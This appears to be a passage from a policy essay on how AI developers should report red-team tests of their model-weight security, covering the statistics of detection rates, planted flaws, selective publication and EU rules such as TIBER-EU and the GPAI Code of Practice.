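> From 2 March to 22 May 2026, four outside testers spent 1,920 hours trying to copy out a dummy file that we guard the same way as our model weights. They started with an ordinary employee's laptop and account. They were allowed to send phishing emails and phone our staff, but not to offer bribes or attack our cloud providers. In ten earlier exercises at similar companies, this team reached a separately guarded file six times. In this test, it took over our office network but never entered the network that holds the weights. Our controls blocked all 14 routes it tried, and it had no others in mind when the test ended.

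The team's record is more useful than a list of qualifications. The team succeeded in six of ten exercises, and some of the other four targets may have been secure, so its chance of finding an open route when one exists was probably at least 0.6. If so, its failure here at least doubles the odds that the weights are secure, before a reader considers why it failed. Ten exercises are a small sample, and the estimate assumes that this developer's open routes, if it has any, are no harder to find than those at the other companies.

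A clean report must state person-hours because "12 weeks" can describe very different amounts of work. Four people working full time for 12 weeks put in about one person-year, while two people working half time put in a quarter of that. Under the effort formula, T / (T + A), the chance that the defenses would withstand a criminal group of RAND's OC3 class is 29% after the first exercise and 9% after the second.

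### Planting weaknesses to measure the detection chance

A team's record is only an indirect guide to d, because nobody knows which of its earlier targets were secure. A developer can measure d more directly by planting flaws before the exercise and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds eight of ten, d is about 0.8 for flaws of that kind, so the team would miss such a flaw about one time in five. Software engineers call this method error seeding and use it to estimate how many bugs their tests miss.

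Ten planted weaknesses give only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate. A team that finds eight could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%, so its failure to break in could multiply the odds that the weights are secure by anything from 1.8 to 40. If the team found 80 of 100, that range would narrow to 3.4 to 7.9. Planting 100 weaknesses in one company's systems would be reckless, but a testing firm could combine results from many clients.

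Finding one flaw is also easier than completing a route to the weights. If a thief needs to chain three flaws and the team has an independent 80% chance of finding each, the team will find all three only about 51% of the time. The developer could instead plant a complete route to a dummy file. If the testers use it, the organisers can tell them it was planted, close it and let them continue.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The person planting them can only choose known kinds of flaw, and a flaw newly added to an old system may look suspicious because the change is recent. The real flaws that remain at a well-tested company are also the ones that earlier testers missed.

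This last effect can be large. For example, a company might start with 100 easy flaws, which a team finds 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it finds 30% of the time. After one test, the company fixes everything the team found, leaving 5 easy flaws and 70 hard ones. If it then plants equal numbers of easy and hard flaws, a similar team will find about 63% of the planted flaws but only about 34% of the real ones.

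The error can go the other way if an insider uses detailed knowledge of the company to hide a flaw unusually well. One compromise is to use real flaws that the developer's own staff find shortly before the exercise and leave open while the testers work. These flaws arose naturally, but the staff's methods may miss the same kinds of flaw as the testers' methods.

With either method, a real thief could use the same openings. CISA's team got into the infrastructure organisation through a web shell that an earlier tester had left behind, so the developer would need to watch every planted flaw closely and remove it afterwards. An outsider should choose the flaws, because a developer that wants an impressive detection rate could plant ones that are easy to find.

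### When developers publish only the clean reports

A clean report is much weaker evidence if the developer ran several tests and published only the best result. If an insecure developer hires five teams, each with an independent 90% chance of finding an open route, all five will succeed 59% of the time (0.9^5). In the other 41% of cases, at least one team fails and the developer has a clean report to publish.

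A secure developer would always have a clean report, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.41, or about 2.4. It would have been 10 if the developer had run only one test. The last column below is calculated from a prior probability of 30% that the weights are secure.

| Tests run | Chance that an insecure developer gets a clean report | Likelihood ratio | Chance of security afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
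| 1 | 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.3 | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 61% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 51% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 40% |

Readers usually don't know how many tests the developer ran. If they think it equally likely that it ran one test or ran five and hid the failures, the ratio is about 3.9. An honest developer that ran only one test therefore gets much less credit than it deserves, so it has a reason to prove how many it ran.

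It can do this by announcing each test in advance and promising to publish the result. If it announces one test and publishes one clean report, the ratio is 10 again. If it publishes only one clean report after announcing five tests, readers can assume that the other four teams got in, and one successful intrusion is enough to show that the weights were insecure.

A public announcement with exact dates would alert the defenders and spoil the test. The developer could announce only how many tests it will run that year, or give a dated notice to an outside auditor before each one. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the notice, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but lets anyone check later that nobody has changed it.

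The announcement should also fix the objectives. A team with five objectives and an independent 90% chance of reaching each will miss at least one of them 41% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report that expert attackers failed to reach that objective.

Running several tests can be honest, since many developers will fix the routes that one team finds, hire another team and repeat until a team fails. The earlier successes don't show that the weights are still insecure, because the developer has closed those routes, and the last team's failure still has a likelihood ratio of 10. But readers need to know about the earlier successes, because a company where four teams in a row found a way in is more likely to have a fifth open route.

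### What European rules require

TIBER-EU is a common framework for red-team tests of European financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) published it in 2018 and updated it in January 2025 (ECB, 2025). Each test produces several documents, including a confidential report by the testers and an attestation, which certifies that the firm took the test under the rules.

ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) covers most of the eight details, while ECB's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025) covers few of them.

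| Detail | Testers' report | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Flags reached and not reached | Business functions in scope, but no results |
| Starting position | Attack scenarios, and any leg-ups | Not required |
| Person-hours | A timeline, but no count of hours | Calendar days of active testing |
| Skills and record | Not required | Whether the firm used its own staff, or outside testers who fell short of the requirements |
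| Methods allowed | Techniques that worked and failed, and departures from the plan | Not required |
| Furthest point reached | Successful and unsuccessful attack paths | Not required |
| Why the attempt ended | What the testers could have done with more time and resources | Not required |
| Date | Timeline of the test | Start and end dates |

Under the ECB's guidance, the testers' report should also state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. A team may imitate a state attacker and then find that an ordinary hacker with existing tools could have done the same.

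A bank that lost every flag could receive an attestation with the same wording as a bank that lost none, so the attestation doesn't count as a clean report. It can also be old, because the rules require a test only every three years, according to *DORA TLPT*, an unofficial summary. If there is a 5% chance each month that a new attack route opens, and nobody closes any, a 73% probability of security falls to 12% over three years.

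AI developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to naming the attackers they intend to stop. The list must include insiders, as well as outside groups of roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's OC3.

The code then calls for "frequent red-teaming as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks", along with regular outside security reviews, bug bounties and "periodic personnel integrity testing". The last could cover bribery, which red teams rarely test. But the code doesn't set a minimum length, an objective or a starting position for the red-teaming, so a 12-week attempt to copy the weights and a one-week attempt to enter the office network would both count. It also doesn't list what the testers should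 report.

The same code is much more specific about tests of what a model can do. It suggests at least 20 business days for most of these evaluations and requires developers to describe the access and resources they gave the evaluators. Developers must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Similar requirements for intrusion tests would provide many of the missing details.

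Signatories must also keep an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights of an unreleased model. If the testers' report stated what share of those locations they were allowed to attack, readers could tell whether a failed attempt covered all the copies or just one.

Developers report to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules. They must explain how their security measures stop the attackers they named. They must also include any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The public receives only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Developers may remove details that would weaken their security.

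The AI Office can also request more information. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the requests were meant to find out how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Asking for the eight details would fit that aim.

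### Secrecy and trusted reviewers

Developers have a good reason to keep some of these details secret. If a thief reads that testers took over the office network but were then stopped by the need for a second person's approval, the thief knows where to begin and what to prepare for. Common Criteria scores show roughly how much such details could help an attacker. If an attack scores 25 points, including 11 because it requires knowing critical secrets, publishing those secrets reduces the score to 14. The product's rating then drops from the top level of resistance to "enhanced-basic".

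Most of the eight details carry much less risk. A thief gains little from knowing that four people spent 1,920 hours on a test last spring, or that they started with an employee's laptop. The furthest point reached and the reason the attempt ended are the most dangerous to publish in full. A list of forbidden methods could also point thieves towards untested routes, although most of them would guess that testers can't bribe anyone.

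A trusted reviewer could read the sensitive parts in confidence and publish a short verdict, such as "controls blocked every route the team tried". The ECB already has a version of this arrangement for financial firms. The firm keeps the testers' report, but must at least let the official who oversees the test read all of it on the firm's premises. The testers must also replace the firm's name with a codename and keep a register of every copy, so that the review doesn't give spies an easier target.

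The reviewer's verdict is useful even if it is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, a reader who knew only that the team had failed gave the developer a 38% chance of being secure, and learning that controls had blocked every route raised this to 81%. If the reviewer mistakenly gives that verdict to one in five of the teams that failed for other reasons, it raises the probability to only 59%, which is still far above 38%.

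A reviewer paid by the developer may make more of these mistakes in the developer's favour. Regulators face less of that pressure. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces an EU regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that covers how the European Commission appoints independent experts and protects confidential information. However, the regulation concerns evaluations of AI models, for which the Commission can request source code and access to the model through APIs. The Commission would probably need separate arrangements for experts to examine a red team's report on a developer's network and tell the public what kind of failure they found.
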